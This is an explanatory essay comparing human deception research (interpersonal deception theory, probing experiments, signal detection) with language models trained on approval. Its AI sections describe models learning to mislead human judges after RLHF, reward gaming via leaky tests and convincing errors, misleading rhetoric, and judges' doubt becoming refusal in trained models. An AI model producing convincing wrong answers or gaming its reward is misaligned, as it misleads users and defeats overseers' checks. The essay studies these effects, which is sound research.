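# How deceivers adapt to their judges: interpersonal deception theory and models trained on approval

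## Senders, judges and false acceptance

Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon developed in the 1990s, treats lying as an exchange in which the liar watches the listener for signs of disbelief and changes the story, or the way they tell it, in response. Developers also change language models in response to an audience. They collect ratings of a model's outputs, from people or other models, and adjust the model until its outputs score better. Both settings have a sender, the person or model that produces a message, and a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept it. What happens to the judge's mistakes when the judge's reactions shape the sender?

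If a sender ignores the judge, the judge's error rate stays roughly constant and some share of bad messages gets through. A sender who adapts to the judge may drift towards messages the judge gets wrong. This drift can happen in two different ways.

### Adapting in conversation and adapting through training

Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, lists what a liar in conversation has to do: recall the truth, decide whether to depart from it, invent an alternative, check the invention against known facts and estimate how likely the listener is to be suspicious. The liar also adapts to the listener's feedback as the conversation goes on. According to the summary of interpersonal deception theory in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, a review of lie-detection methods, each party monitors the other and responds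 to cues. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995), in *Interpersonal Deception*, found that an interviewer's suspicion changed how interviewees behaved.

This kind of adaptation requires a sender who has a goal, can see a reaction that threatens it, and holds a belief about the facts. *Deceptive realities* (Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, 1996) describes deceivers as building a version of reality "contrary to what they hold to be true". The process need not be deliberate calculation, and Burgoon stresses that much of it can be goal-driven and yet "largely automatic". But a sender with no belief about the facts has nothing to contradict and so cannot be a deceiver.

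Liars cannot adapt to a judge whose reactions they cannot see, and most laboratory studies of lie detection put them in this position. According to *Deceptively simple*, only 9% of the studies in a large meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo had any real interaction between the liar and the judge. Judges usually watch, hear or read recorded statements, so the liar gets no feedback. The best-known figures on human lie detection therefore describe senders who could not respond to doubt.

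Training, by contrast, can change a model without showing it any reaction while it writes. Each finished answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. These small changes add up over thousands of answers. The process needs varied outputs and a reward that ranks them, but the model need not know which of its answers are wrong or aim to mislead. If wrong answers with a quotation score better than wrong answers without one, quotations will become more common.

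This process can happen even without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied language models that judge answers without an answer key. The judge's approval exceeded the answers' accuracy even under "best-of-N" selection, where several answers are sampled and the one the judge scores highest is kept. The errors that survived selection were still the convincing ones, although the model's parameters never changed.

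In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) reached a similar interpretation using a different judge. Zhang trained small coding models against short test suites that always accept certain wrong programs. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and the share of these programs among rewarded outputs did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang interprets this as selection among existing errors rather than learned exploitation, and limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over that short run. The result is also evidence against a simple rule that models will produce more of any error that earns reward.

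A model could still have the right answer and argue for the wrong one, but a rise in accepted errors is poor evidence that it does. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines indifference to whether a statement is true, a condition between honesty and lying. It reports that after training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, while misleading language became more frequent. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%.

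### How training on approval works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) outlines it in three steps.

1. People rate a set of outputs, often by reading two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the number each answer receives. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.
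3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model has seen only the sort of answers that raters saw.

Developers use a reward model because paying people to rate every answer during training would cost too much. The human judge's reactions therefore reach the sender indirectly, through the reward model.

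Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people use "RLHF" for several overlapping methods, some of which skip the separate reward model and adjust the model directly on the preference data. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two more sources of reward now used alongside human feedback: automatic checks against a known solution, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, where a language model grades an answer against written criteria. The automatic check or grading model takes the human rater's place as judge, and each makes errors of its own.

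Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people conflate when they casually call a model "better". True correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it takes experts without a time limit, or something equally expensive. Human approval is what people give under ordinary conditions, when they are short of time and inclined to favour answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, such as the reward model's output, and it reflects both the raters' weaknesses and any mistakes the reward model adds.

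Training directly optimizes only the proxy reward. Correctness may rise with it, as developers hope. The model may also find outputs that score well with the reward model but look plainly bad to people, who reject them, so the harm is small. The problem is more serious when proxy reward and human approval rise together but correctness does not. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because nobody set out to produce it. They measured it in human judges, who accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. They also point out that it is harder for a model to reach than ordinary gaming of the reward, because the model gets no direct human approval during training, and outputs that exploit the reward model must also mislead people.

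*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small numerical example to show how a fairly good proxy goes wrong. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
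| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, answers with higher proxy reward tend to be better, and average quality is 0.74. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the proxy reward and λ is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, probability mostly moves from answer 2 to answer 1, and average quality rises to 0.82. With λ at 0.002, nearly all the probability goes to answer 3, which the model rarely gave before training, and average quality falls to 0.40. A developer who checked quality only after light training (λ = 0.1) would have seen an improvement.

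### Measuring a judge's errors

The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong or deceptive messages that a judge accepts as right or honest. Comparing the rate before and after training can mislead, because training can change which answers are wrong. If training removes the blatant errors and leaves the subtle ones, the rate goes up even though no answer has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

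Judges also reject things they should accept, and a trained model can learn this fault. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when an AI judge wrongly rejects in a systematic pattern, the pattern generalises, and the judge's doubt becomes refusal in the trained model.

The false acceptance rate has a more basic limitation. It rises when a judge becomes easier to please, and it rises when a judge becomes worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It supposes that every message leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, here how right the message looks. Correct messages look more right on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The judge accepts whatever passes a threshold, the response criterion. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, which the theory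 measures in standard deviations and writes as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of correct messages accepted) − z(share of wrong messages accepted)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two apart. The measure of the criterion, c, is minus the average of the same two z values, and a negative c means a lenient judge. Both formulas assume that the judge's impressions follow bell curves with equal spread.

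In an invented example, a judge accepts 80% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After the developer trains the model on the judge's approval, false acceptance rises from 40% to 65%. The table gives two ways this could have happened.

| Invented case | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
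| After: a more lenient judge | 90% | 65% | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| After: a less discerning judge | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | −0.61 |

A judge who only lowered the threshold, keeping d′ at 1.09, would accept about 93% of correct answers when false acceptance reached 65%. The lenient judge accepts 90%, so most of the change is leniency, with a small loss of discernment. The less discerning judge treats correct answers exactly as before but has lost more than half of d′, because the wrong answers now look more like right ones. (The value in the c column also changes for this judge, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and the change in the wrong answers has moved that midpoint upwards.) False acceptance rises from 40% to 65% for both judges, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them.

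The difference matters when someone tries to fix the problem by making the judges stricter. If both become strict enough that they again accept only 40% of wrong answers, the lenient judge will still accept about 74% of correct answers, but the other will accept about 58%.

Zhou's experiment gives a real example of both rates. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. It then judged its own answers without a key, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. A hidden check against the answer key, not used in training, showed that false acceptance rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 0.96. d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5, which is a loss of discernment rather than greater leniency. Since one model was both sender and judge, the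 judge might have changed. Zhou therefore showed the new wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, which also accepted far more of them than of the old ones.

The same experiment shows how approval can climb with no gain behind it. Zhou writes the judge's overall pass rate as

pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false acceptance rate)

The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Because about 80% of the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate had about 80% of the weight in the pass rate.

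Research on human lie detection has mostly reported a simpler figure, the percentage of judgments that are correct, which averages about 54%. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, object that this percentage mixes discernment with the judge's general tendency to say "truth" or "lie". The invented judges illustrate the problem. When half the answers are correct, the lenient judge gets 62.5% of decisions right, down from 70%. When nine in ten are correct, the same judge gets 84.5% right, up from 78%, although d′ is the same reduced value in both cases. In that literature, a "hit" is usually a lie that the judge calls a lie, so a false acceptance is a "miss", but this difference in labels does not change d′.

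Human judges tend to start out lenient. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, defines truth bias as the tendency to believe or presume that another person's communication is honest, whether or not it is, and credits the term to a 1986 paper by Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks. He measures it as the share of all messages that a judge calls honest, which has always exceeded one half in his own experiments. As a result, people judge truths more accurately than lies. His explanation, truth-default theory, is that lies are rare enough for belief to be a sensible starting point. As *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises the theory, people become suspicious only after a strong trigger, such as an inconsistency or a third party's warning. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that language models instructed to work from truth-default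 theory generally called more messages truthful, whether or not they were, and that the size of the bias depended heavily on what the messages were about. Like the false acceptance rate, Levine's measure can make a judge look more trusting when only the wrong answers have become more convincing. In the invented example, with half the answers correct, the less discerning judge goes from accepting 60% of all messages to accepting about 73% for this reason alone.

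## Interpersonal deception theory and its experiments on suspicion

A judge who believes nearly everything gives a liar little to react to. Buller and Burgoon's theory covers the whole course of a deceptive conversation, but its distinctive part concerns how a judge's doubt shows, whether the liar notices it, and what the liar does next. *Interpersonal Deception Theory* (Buller and Burgoon, 1996) states the theory in full as 18 general propositions. By then they and their colleagues had been running experiments for several years, so most of the evidence below is older than that paper.

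### Strategy and leakage

Earlier theories mostly explained the signs of lying by what goes on inside the liar. The psychologist Miron Zuckerman and colleagues published one of the most influential, four-factor theory, in 1981. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* lists the four factors as general arousal, emotions such as guilt and anxiety, mental effort, and the liar's attempts to control their behaviour. Psychologists use the term "leakage" for the signs that liars fail to control.

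Buller and Burgoon kept leakage, which they class as nonstrategic behaviour. This category also covers nervousness, signs of unpleasant feeling, and clumsy performance. They added strategic behaviour, which is what liars do to be believed, and divided it into three kinds. Information management affects the content of the liar's answers, which are vague, hesitant or ambiguous. Behaviour management means giving shorter answers and being less involved in the conversation, which limits what the liar gives away and discourages further questions. Image management means staying poised and friendly so that suspicion does not arise.

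The strategic and nonstrategic sides are hard to keep apart in practice. Burgoon and Buller (1994), in the third report of their *Interpersonal Deception* series, point out that a liar in conversation has to seem sincere, hide nerves, take turns smoothly and listen attentively at the same time. They expect this to be too much for most people. Trying harder to look honest can also give a liar away. Hearn's *Interpersonal Deception Theory: Ten Lessons for Negotiators*, a lawyer's summary of the 1996 paper, quotes Buller and Burgoon as arguing that image and behaviour management, taken to extremes, make a person rigid and inexpressive.

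A liar's behaviour also depends on whether they invent something (falsification), leave something out (concealment) or dodge the issue (equivocation). In *Interpersonal Deception VII*, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues (1994) found that participants rated equivocation as the briefest, vaguest and most hesitant type, and falsification as the least so. Yet liars were best at suppressing their outward behaviour when they equivocated and worst when they falsified.

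### Five propositions about suspicion

In the theory, suspicion lies midway between trusting a message and expecting it to be false. Propositions 12 to 16 deal with it, and "receiver" in them means the judge:

12. Receivers show suspicion through a mixture of strategic and nonstrategic behaviour.
13. Senders perceive suspicion when it is present.
14. Suspicion, whether actual or only perceived, increases both the strategic and the nonstrategic behaviour of senders.
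15. Displays of deception and of suspicion change over time.
16. Reciprocity is the main way in which senders and receivers adapt to each other.

Reciprocity means that if one person leans in, smiles or stiffens, the other tends to do the same. The alternative is compensation, as when one person presses harder and the other withdraws.

According to Proposition 12, a suspicious interviewer may try to hide their doubt and fail, as a liar may with a lie. Hearn reports that, in Buller and Burgoon's account, liars sense suspicion better than judges sense deception.

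Proposition 14, which describes the feedback from judge to sender, also applies to honest senders. A truthful person who meets unexpected doubt may tense up or start over-explaining, and the judge may mistake this for guilt. Researchers call this the Othello error, after Shakespeare's jealous husband.

### One exchange, from lie to judgement

An invented conversation, based on one of the topics in Burgoon and Buller's interviews, shows how the propositions fit together. An interviewer asks a student whether she would ever let someone else take the blame for something she had done. She once did that, but she answers that she never would.

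The interviewer finds this a little too good. He is unlikely to accuse her, because suspicious people seldom confront a speaker and usually ask for more information. He asks her in a friendly tone to explain her answer, but he has paused for longer than usual and is now watching her closely, so some of his doubt shows (proposition 12).

She notices the pause (proposition 13). She now needs an explanation that fits her first answer, and she needs to look unworried by the question. She describes a time when she owned up to a mistake at work, keeps the details thin, looks him in the eye and smiles, but her voice is tighter than before. The smile is strategic behavior and the tight voice is leakage, and his question has increased both (proposition 14).

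He smiles back, she relaxes, and after another minute they look like any two people chatting comfortably (propositions 15 and 16). Under proposition 17, his final judgement of her honesty depends on his remaining suspicion, his truth bias, his skill at reading people and her behaviour at the end. In *Deceptive realities*, Burgoon and colleagues also suggest three social reasons for him to accept her story: people assume that a conversation partner is cooperating, he has to meet the demands of the conversation itself, and their relationship may discourage him from challenging her.

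The exchange could have gone wrong for her at several points. He might have hidden his doubt completely, or her smile might have looked fixed and made him more doubtful. The experiments tested how often liars notice suspicion and respond to it convincingly.

### Interviewers who hid their doubts

Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock (1991) ran the first experiment in the series. Each interviewer questioned a friend or a stranger, who lied or told the truth. The researchers led half of the interviewers to be suspicious, and half of the interviewers probed for more information. Crossing these conditions let the researchers test separately whether suspicion, follow-up questions and knowing the person helped to expose a lie.

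The suspicious interviewers asked follow-up questions that sounded less suspicious than those of the other interviewers. The researchers took this as an attempt to hide the suspicion from the interviewees. The attempt did not fully work, as interviewees still perceived suspicion accurately and were more sensitive to it in friends than in strangers. The suspicious interviewers' nonverbal behaviour also showed signs of harder thinking, perhaps because they were scrutinising the answers.

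Liars who perceived suspicion changed their behaviour, and changed it more when the interviewer probed. They hid signs of arousal and acted more positively. Neither probing nor suspicion nor familiarity made interviewers better at detecting deception.

This is good evidence for the early steps of the exchange, in which the interviewer's doubt shows and the liar notices it. The evidence that perceiving doubt *causes* liars to change their manner is weaker. The researchers could control which interviewers were made suspicious, but not which interviewees perceived suspicion, and lies drew more suspicious-sounding questions than truths did. Liars who perceived suspicion may therefore have differed from those who did not in how well their lies were going.

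Suspicious judges' failure to detect more lies does not show that the liars' adjustments worked, either. The result would be the same if the liars had not adjusted and suspicion had given the judges no extra information. Later research found that questioning speakers can make judges more likely to believe them, whether or not they are lying, but the cause of this effect is disputed.

Burgoon and Buller later described the 1991 results as mixed, with many signs that the liars' efforts had failed. They reported a similar split in two earlier experiments. In a 1987 experiment by Buller and Aune, liars controlled their behaviour better with people they knew than with strangers, but did not show the positive, image-building behaviour the researchers expected. In a 1989 experiment, liars who faced follow-up questions looked at the interviewer more and kept their faces more animated than truth-tellers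 did.

Weiler and Weinstein (1972) provide the clearest example of liars responding to suspicion differently from honest people. They expected a suspicious interviewer to prompt the same efforts to seem credible from honest and dishonest interviewees. Instead, honest interviewees made more of these efforts with a supportive interviewer, and liars made more with a suspicious one.

### How liars changed during the interview

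The most detailed results come from a larger experiment reported by Burgoon and Buller (1994) and again, with a focus on suspicion, by Burgoon and colleagues (1995). The two papers are separate analyses of the same interviews, so they are not independent confirmations.

The participants were 240 students in 120 pairs, 63 of friends and 57 of strangers. One member of each pair interviewed the other about personal values, using 16 statements that the interviewee had already marked true or false on a questionnaire. Half of the interviewees were told to be truthful throughout. The rest were told to answer the first five questions truthfully and then lie as convincingly as they could.

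After the fifth question, an assistant walked through the next room and caught the interviewer's eye. The researchers had told interviewers in the moderate-suspicion group that this would mean the assistant doubted the interviewee's answers. They had told those in the high-suspicion group that it would mean the interviewee had lied, and that people who lie once are likely to lie again. The remaining interviewers had received no such explanation. Because the researchers assigned suspicion without regard to who was lying, some honest interviewees also faced a suspicious interviewer.

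Interviewers rated liars as giving briefer answers, avoiding eye contact more, being more nervous and making a poorer impression than truthful partners. These effects were modest, as lying accounted for about 4% to 8% of the variation in each rating. The liars agreed that they had made a poor impression. Interviewers also reported more suspicion of liars, with an average of 4.15 compared with 3.10 for truthful partners. This difference was larger than the one produced by either suspicion instruction.

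Trained observers who did not know the study's purpose then rated two one-minute segments of video, the first starting just after the lying began and the second starting two minutes later. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Observers' rating | Liars, early | Liars, late | Truth-tellers, early | Truth-tellers, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed posture and movement | 4.48 | 4.75 | 4.70 | 4.79 |
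| Pleasant face | 4.36 | 4.57 | 4.68 | 4.69 |

The liars began less relaxed and less pleasant than the truth-tellers, then closed most of the gap. The difference in relaxation shrank from 0.22 to 0.04, and the difference in pleasantness from 0.32 to 0.12. This fits the theory's claim that deceivers monitor and repair their own performance. The relaxation result is less certain, because observers often disagreed about how relaxed someone was and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

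The repair came too late or was too small to win the interviewers over. They still rated liars lower on general behaviour (5.50 against 5.96) and on seeming receptive and trustworthy (4.79 against 5.32). Burgoon and Buller concluded that if the liars' aim was a favourable image, "they were not very successful at it". Holding back may have hurt them, since people expect a conversation partner to be engaged. The researchers suggested that liars might succeed with more time, as these interviews lasted only about five minutes after the signal.

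Whether suspicion drove the repair is less clear. In the observers' ratings, liars and truth-tellers differed by about the same amount whether or not the interviewer was suspicious. But the 1995 paper found that suspicion affected how interviewees behaved, and that moderately and highly suspicious interviewers behaved differently. These results can all be true if suspicion changed the behavior of honest and lying interviewees in much the same way. In that case, interviewees were adapting to the judge, but this did not particularly help the liars.

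Only two of the interviewers' own ratings showed liars responding differently, and both results depended on who was asking the questions. The table gives the average rating of the interviewee's nervousness.

| Interviewee | No suspicion | Moderate suspicion | High suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, lying | 2.75 | 3.25 | 4.70 |
| Stranger, truthful | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| Friend, lying | 4.04 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
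| Friend, truthful | 2.83 | 2.95 | 3.50 |

Strangers who lied to a highly suspicious interviewer looked far more nervous than strangers who told the truth. Friends who lied looked less nervous when the interviewer was suspicious than when the interviewer was not. Their lies also seemed least vague under high suspicion, and Burgoon and Buller thought the friends may have felt a need to make them more concrete. Each number comes from only about ten pairs, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

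The evidence on reciprocity is similar. Across all pairs, the two people tended to match each other in closeness and eye contact (a correlation of 0.42) and in facial pleasantness (0.43). Lying combined with suspicion seemed to disturb some matching. For relaxation, the correlation was 0.51 in pairs with neither lying nor suspicion and −0.09 in pairs with both. For vocal pleasantness, it rose from −0.02 to 0.51 between the same groups. Each group had only about 20 pairs, and the researchers counted only the change in relaxation as statistically significant. Even that is doubtful, because the reported z of 1.75 corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about 0.08.

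Two features of the design may have hidden a stronger effect of suspicion. First, the researchers told every liar that they wanted to know whether conversation partners could detect lies, so even liars with an unsuspicious partner had reason to be careful. Second, the effect of the high-suspicion instruction seems to have weakened during the interviews. In a separate check, the researchers stopped 40 people just after the signal, and those given the high-suspicion instruction had the strongest expectation of lying. But by the end of the full interviews, highly suspicious interviewers reported no more suspicion than moderately suspicious ones. Their doubts may have faded as they talked, or the conversation may have affected the ratings they gave afterwards.

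Burgoon and Buller found that liars improved their manner during a conversation but still looked worse than honest people. They did not measure how accurately the interviewers judged honesty, because they had alerted only some interviewers to possible lying. The experiment therefore gives no false acceptance rate and does not show how a warning changes a judge's accuracy.

### Objections to the theory

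*Investigative Interviewing Research* describes interpersonal deception theory as an exception in a field that has generally overlooked how sender and receiver interact, but adds that the theory "has proven controversial". Much of the controversy concerns whether it explains deception. The psychologists Bella DePaulo, Matthew Ansfield and Kathy Bell complained in 1996 that they could not find the "why" question it was meant to answer, and that "no central explanatory mechanism is ever described". In their view, its 18 propositions describe the stages of a deceptive conversation without explaining why they unfold as they do.

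Buller and Burgoon's own work offers a fair defence of the theory's breadth. They hold that goals, motives and mental abilities are necessary to explain a deceptive conversation but are not enough, because each person's behaviour is also an immediate cause of the other's. They also argue that a liar pursues several aims at once, such as being believed, keeping a relationship and managing emotion. On this view, a theory with a single cause would leave out most of what happens. This defence does not explain which aim takes priority when two conflict, and such conflicts are central to the experiments, for example when holding back protects the lie but spoils the impression the liar makes.

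The objection about testability is harder to answer, because it is difficult to think of a result that would have counted against Proposition 14. According to the proposition, suspicion increases both strategic behaviour, which should make a liar look calmer, and nonstrategic behaviour, which should make the liar look more nervous. In the nervousness table, the friends fit the first half of the proposition and the strangers fit the second.

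Buller and Burgoon present the propositions as general statements from which researchers can derive specific, testable hypotheses. The results could have contradicted some of their own hypotheses, such as their 1994 prediction that liars would be more nervous, vaguer and less pleasant than truth-tellers. The journal issue that published the theory also included a further study of suspicion, *Testing interpersonal deception theory* (Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, 1996).

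The 1994 paper made no prediction about suspicion itself, though, because earlier findings conflicted. Burgoon and Buller instead asked whether suspicion would reduce the signs of lying or make them worse, and whether liars and interviewers would match or compensate for each other's behaviour. Two years later, these questions became propositions 14 and 16. The 1994 results helped shape those propositions, so they cannot serve as an independent test of them.

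Later work from Burgoon's group added evidence but did not settle the matter. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) reports on a five-year project for the US Air Force with 27 experiments and 3,380 participants. Suspicion was one of six factors that affected liars' behaviour, judges' accuracy or both. The verbal signs of lying varied from study to study, which the researchers attribute to differences in planning time, formality, stakes and other circumstances. With more time to plan, for instance, a liar can add detail to seem believable. In the researchers' view, adaptive deception should produce such variation. A critic could reply that a theory with enough of these conditions can fit any result.

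The theory's claim that liars adjust to their judges does not depend on its claims about leakage, which later research has weakened. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* describes interpersonal deception theory as an expansion of four-factor theory, which researchers have largely abandoned since a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues found most signs of lying to be faint and unreliable. It also cites a recent survey in which deception researchers had a low opinion of leakage as a guide to lying. One of its two authors is Levine, whose truth-default theory is a rival, but the weakness of these signs is not in much dispute. That weakness undermines the idea that a suspicious judge could catch liars by watching for nerves.

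That claim has some support from outside Burgoon's group. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* describes a game in which speakers chose when to lie and a listener tried to guess when they were lying. The results suggest that listeners' likely expectations about a liar's speech and gestures influenced how the liars behaved. A liar who knows what judges distrust can avoid it before a judge shows any doubt.

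## Why questioned speakers are believed more

In several experiments from the 1980s and early 1990s, questioning speakers led judges to rate both liars and honest speakers as more honest, and did not help them tell the two apart. This is surprising because asking questions seems an obvious remedy when the outward signs of lying are faint. A liar who is questioned has to invent more, and the new material may contradict the old. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, call the rise in honesty ratings the probing effect, after "probe", a question that challenges an answer or asks for more detail. The effect appeared among friends and strangers, with suspicious and unsuspicious judges, and even when the judge only watched someone else ask the questions.

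According to interpersonal deception theory, questioned speakers are believed more because they notice the doubt behind a question and perform better. But judges may also take a shortcut, trusting a speaker more simply because someone questioned the speaker and got an answer. The judges' ratings rise in both cases, but the speaker adapts only in the first.

### Interviewers who asked why

*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) analysed 148 interviews in which students questioned other students about their answers to a personality test. The researchers had told about half of the speakers to be honest and the rest to lie about every answer. For the first minute, the interviewers asked only for "true" or "false" answers. Half of them then began asking for the reasons behind each answer, while the others carried on as before. None of the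 interviewers knew that some speakers were lying.

Interviewers who asked speakers for reasons rated them as more honest than those who didn't, averaging 11.25 against 10.19 on the sum of two rating items. Whether the speaker was lying made no reliable difference. Afterwards, the researchers told the interviewers that some speakers might have lied and asked for a verdict of truth or lie. Asking for reasons had no effect on these verdicts. Perhaps the disclosure removed the effect, or a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to detect it.

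Buller and colleagues suggested that the questions conveyed doubt and that liars responded by controlling their manner. They pointed to eye contact, which rose significantly among probed liars but not among probed truth-tellers. However, the average increases were almost the same, at about 4.9 seconds for liars and 4.8 seconds for truth-tellers between the 15 seconds before the first probe and the 15 seconds after it.

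The amount of talking changed much more. Probed speakers talked for roughly 7 to 9 seconds in each 15-second period, and the others for about one second, because their interviewers wanted only a single word. An explanation gives a listener more to go on than the word "true", so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the longer answer.

### The case against adaptation

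Levine and McCornack first challenged the adaptation explanation in 1996, in the journal *Human Communication Research*. Buller, Stiff and Burgoon replied in the same issue with *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction*. Levine and McCornack later listed it among the works that treat adaptation as the most plausible explanation of the probing effect.

In their 2001 paper, Levine and McCornack break the explanation into three steps. A probe makes the speaker think the judge may be suspicious, the speaker then acts more honest, and this persuades the judge. Only the 1991 experiment on suspicious interviewers had tested the first two steps. In it, speakers sensed more suspicion when the questions sounded sceptical, but probing itself did not significantly increase the suspicion they perceived. Six of their behaviours were related to perceived suspicion, with correlations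 of only 0.13 to 0.19 in size. These effects are weak, given that they are meant to explain a correlation of 0.57 between probing and belief.

The third step has a further problem, because adaptation can win over judges only if speakers change the behaviours that judges rely on. Levine and McCornack took from a 1981 review six behaviours that people associate with lying and use to judge it. To look honest, a speaker should hold the listener's gaze for longer, shift posture less, answer sooner, make fewer speech errors, hesitate less and speak at a lower pitch. Earlier experiments had found nine effects of probing on these behaviours, and six of them, including more pauses and more stumbling over words, should have made speakers look less honest. By Levine and McCornack's count, only one experiment in five fitted the adaptation account. It was a simulated police interview that Aldert Vrij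 published in 1995.

This count is a little harsh. It includes Weiler and Weinstein's interviews as a failure because suspicious and supportive questions produced similar numbers of credibility-boosting statements overall, but that total hides the opposite responses of liars and honest interviewees. The six behaviours also leave out what the speakers said, and a speaker who stumbles more but gives a better explanation could still become more convincing.

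### Changing the question and keeping the answer

Levine and McCornack's first study removed adaptation from the experiment. They filmed 17 students explaining their answers to a four-item attitude questionnaire. Beforehand, an assistant had changed two of each student's answers by half the length of the scale, and the student had to defend the changed answers as if they were genuine. The interviewer did not know which answers were false and responded to each one with the same mild request to say more.

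The researchers chose eight students, four lying and four telling the truth about the same item, and made four versions of the tape. One kept the original request. In another, the interviewer first said the answer sounded reasonable before asking for more. In a third, the interviewer challenged the speaker: "I don't think you really circled that." For the last version, the researchers cut the question and joined the two parts of the answer. The speakers said and did the same things on all four tapes.

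Each of the 337 participants watched one tape. They rated the speakers as more honest when the tape included a question. Since the speakers' behaviour was identical with or without the question, the probing effect can occur even when speakers do not adapt.

The study also tested whether questioning makes judges overconfident. McCornack and Parks had found that as people grow closer, they become more confident that they can detect each other's lies, and that this confidence makes them more trusting. Hearing someone questioned might have a similar effect, because judges feel they have enough information. If so, judges should be more confident in their judgments of questioned speakers, and more confident judges should be more likely to believe the speaker. The results did not fit this explanation either.

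The remaining explanation was the shortcut, which Levine and McCornack call the probing heuristic. They tested it in two more studies. Study 2, with 136 participants, had ambiguous results, and Study 3, with 143, had results consistent with the heuristic. The evidence for the heuristic is therefore weaker than the evidence that questioned speakers can be believed more without adapting.

Bond, Malloy and colleagues at New Mexico State University found some further support in an experiment with prison inmates, although they had expected the opposite result. They thought inmates might lean towards disbelief and so trust a speaker less after asking questions. The judges secretly gave a thumbs up or down before their questions and judged again afterwards. Inmates relied on mental shortcuts more than other participants did, and when they judged this way, they too showed the probing effect. However,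 the speakers were present and could adapt, so they may have contributed to the effect.

All eight speakers in the taped study had answered the same mild question, so the study cannot show how speakers respond to open doubt, or whether adapting to it would make them more believable than the judge's shortcut already does. The tape without a question might also have *lowered* trust, because its speakers seem to keep justifying themselves unprompted. A separate group of 134 students rated the tapes' realism and found only the challenging version slightly less natural than the others. This makes clumsy editing an unlikely explanation, but viewers can find a scene natural and still distrust someone who explains too much.

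### Finding out who changed

A rise in belief during an exchange is therefore poor evidence that the sender adapted. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014) reports a similar rise without any questioning. Researchers told three groups of viewers that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, and the viewers judged each statement moment by moment. These figures influenced their early judgements, but all three groups came to favour belief as the statements went on. In their final verdicts, even viewers who expected mostly lies did not lean towards disbelief.

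Researchers can separate the sender's contribution from the judge's with two comparisons. They can hold the sender fixed and vary the judge's situation, as Levine and McCornack did with their tapes, so any difference in belief must come from the judge. They can also expose senders to different reactions and show the resulting messages to fresh judges who cannot tell which reaction each sender faced, so any difference must come from the senders. Zhou made this second kind of comparison with a frozen copy of the original judge.

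An older experiment on probing resembles this second design. Stiff and Miller (1986), in *Come to think of it*, filmed 45 speakers who lied or told the truth to an interviewer whose follow-up questions were either accepting or sceptical. The researchers then replaced these questions on the soundtrack with neutral ones and showed the tapes to 139 observers. The observers rated speakers who had faced sceptical questions as slightly more truthful (a correlation of 0.14), whether or not the speakers were lying. The observers did not hear the sceptical questions, so a shortcut based on hearing a speaker challenged cannot explain this result.

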